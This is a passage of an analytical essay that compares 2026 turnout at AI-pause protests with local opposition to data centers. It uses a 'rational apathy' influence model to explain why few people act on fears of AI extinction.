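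It is harder to say whether the warning led people to contact lawmakers, because ControlAI's count of over 195,000 messages is a running total that doesn't separate out the ones prompted by Coxon.

### How many people marched

Marching takes hours, so it shows more commitment than a signature does. On 28 February 2026, six months before Coxon's post, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march past the London offices of AI companies and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. On 21 November, close to 1,000 people marched to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS.

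Attendance probably grew. Turnout roughly tripled according to the reported figures, but crowd estimates are unreliable, and the main evidence for February is the organisers' own count. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer describes marching with thousands of people. If she was right, the November march was smaller than the one before Coxon's warning. PauseAI's figure is more believable because the group had no reason to understate its own numbers.

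The marchers had different fears. PauseAI organised the February march with groups that had other aims, and Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes a speaker who listed safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity among the protesters' concerns. The November march focused more narrowly on the most advanced systems, and PauseAI UK asked for an international treaty to halt their training. Most of those who came were young. That fits the message test, in which people aged 18 to 24 were the least resistant to warnings of extinction, although young people are common at many protests.

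Two weeks later, a march about everyday harms did not draw a larger crowd. Its invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage and data centers, and does not mention extinction. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that hundreds came on 5 December, compared with around 1,000 in November. If messages about immediate harms mobilized people much better, the December march should have been larger. The comparison is rough, since different groups organized the two events and some people may not have wanted to march twice in a fortnight.

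In the United States, activists held a national walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students took part at a state college north of New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026). At an average of 50 people per rally, the total would be 2,500, or about one American in 136,000, but a few large rallies could have raised the true number well above that.

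Coxon's post can't explain the walkout by itself. Irreplaceable, the group that organised the walkout, launched in August, before he spoke out. Its 18 partner organisations, including a nurses' union, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March, already had members to invite. Its campaign page prominently quotes the extinction warnings, but also lists stolen work, lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage as grievances. Signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In the Boston area, organisers expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026).

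A protest about children also stayed small. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) reports that about 50 people gathered outside Google's New York headquarters in November to oppose AI in schools, with similar rallies in other cities. That is about twice as many as came to OpenAI's office, but few for a city with hundreds of thousands of parents. Some parents may have felt less need to protest because the city's schools had already banned students from using generative AI through eighth grade, as News 12 reported in September. Still, a theme can do well in a message test without drawing a large crowd.

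The November march in London drew about one person for every 70,000 in Britain. Even very successful protests involve only a small share of the population. According to Irreplaceable's campaign page, a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 to call for a nuclear freeze. That was fewer than one in 200 Americans.

These numbers fit the influence account, in which nearly everyone who fears a catastrophe doesn't protest. They fit other explanations just as well, since most people don't protest about anything. The selfish version of rational apathy can't explain why a few hundred or a few thousand people did.

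### Opposition to data centers

People have much less at stake in local disputes over data centers, which house the computers that run AI, than in the risk of extinction, but they have more power over the outcome. Critics object that data centers hum loudly, lower property values, use large amounts of water and electricity, and raise utility bills. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows a New Jersey resident telling local officials to end a project, resign at once or face legal action, while the audience cheers. Opposition rose from 49 percent in a poll early in 2026 to 61 percent in the summer. That rise came before Coxon posted his warning, so his post can't have caused it.

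An example shows why a resident might go to a council meeting and still ignore the risk of extinction. Suppose a planned data center would cost her 10,000 dollars through higher bills and a lower house price. If 100 residents attend the three-hour hearing, they raise the chance that the council rejects the plan by 50 percentage points, so her share of the effect is half a percentage point.

| | Resident at a council hearing | Citizen scrutinizing AI developers |
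|---|---|---|
| Expected stake | 10,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Individual influence | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 million |
| Worth to herself | 50 dollars | 0.1 cents |
| Cost | 90 dollars | 300 dollars |

The resident's stake is a tenth of the citizen's, but going to the hearing is worth 50,000 times as much to her. If she cares only about herself, it still isn't quite worth an evening. A neighbour living beside the site, who would lose 50,000 dollars, gains 250 dollars from going and should attend even if she cares about nobody else. If 1,000 other households would also lose 10,000 dollars each, the first resident should go as long as she gives them at least about 1/1,250 of the weight she gives herself.

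The influence account therefore predicts that people will attend council meetings about data centers more readily than they will write to Congress about extinction. The angry meeting in New Jersey is consistent with that, but one meeting can't show what share of residents take part or how often they stop a project. The 1 in 200 figure is also an assumption. Many councils may approve a project whatever residents say, because it brings in tax revenue.

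In the USC survey, 78 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate data centers, and 76 percent said the same about AI. If people act more on data centers than on AI in general, the reason isn't that more of them are dissatisfied. Most of those who wanted more regulation of data centers have no council decision to influence. In the same survey, 71 percent said they did not trust big technology firms at all to do what is best for society in developing data centers.

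Data centers also seem to have affected statewide elections, where each voter has very little influence, far less than a resident has over a town council. Fortune (2025) reports that anger about electricity bills helped Democrats win major victories in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025. These people were voting anyway, and they didn't have to make any effort to learn that their electricity bills had risen. But they would have to look for information to judge how a developer tests its models.

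Harm that people can see and hear is thus a strong alternative to influence as an explanation. A resident can learn what to expect by listening to the hum of an existing data center, while nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Existing organisations are another possible explanation. Neighbours often already know one another, and environmental groups have opposed power plants and pipelines in the same way for decades. Food & Water Watch, a partner in the October walkout, is one such group. A newcomer to a local dispute may only have to answer an email, while someone worried about extinction first has to find out who is working on it.

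Winning a local dispute also does little to prevent a catastrophe. If a council rejects a data center, the company can build it in another county. The residents still keep their quiet streets and cheaper electricity, which is almost everything they wanted, even if AI development continues at the same pace worldwide. Their effort is therefore compatible with rational apathy about extinction, and many of them may never have thought about extinction.

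Comparing data-center disputes with each other would separate these explanations better than comparing them with the campaign against extinction. Within a town, people who live near the site have more at stake than people across town, but each person has the same influence at the hearing. Across towns, each resident's influence varies with the population, while the noise and the bills can be similar. If influence matters most, a larger share of residents should attend the hearing in a town of 5,000 than in a city of 500,000.
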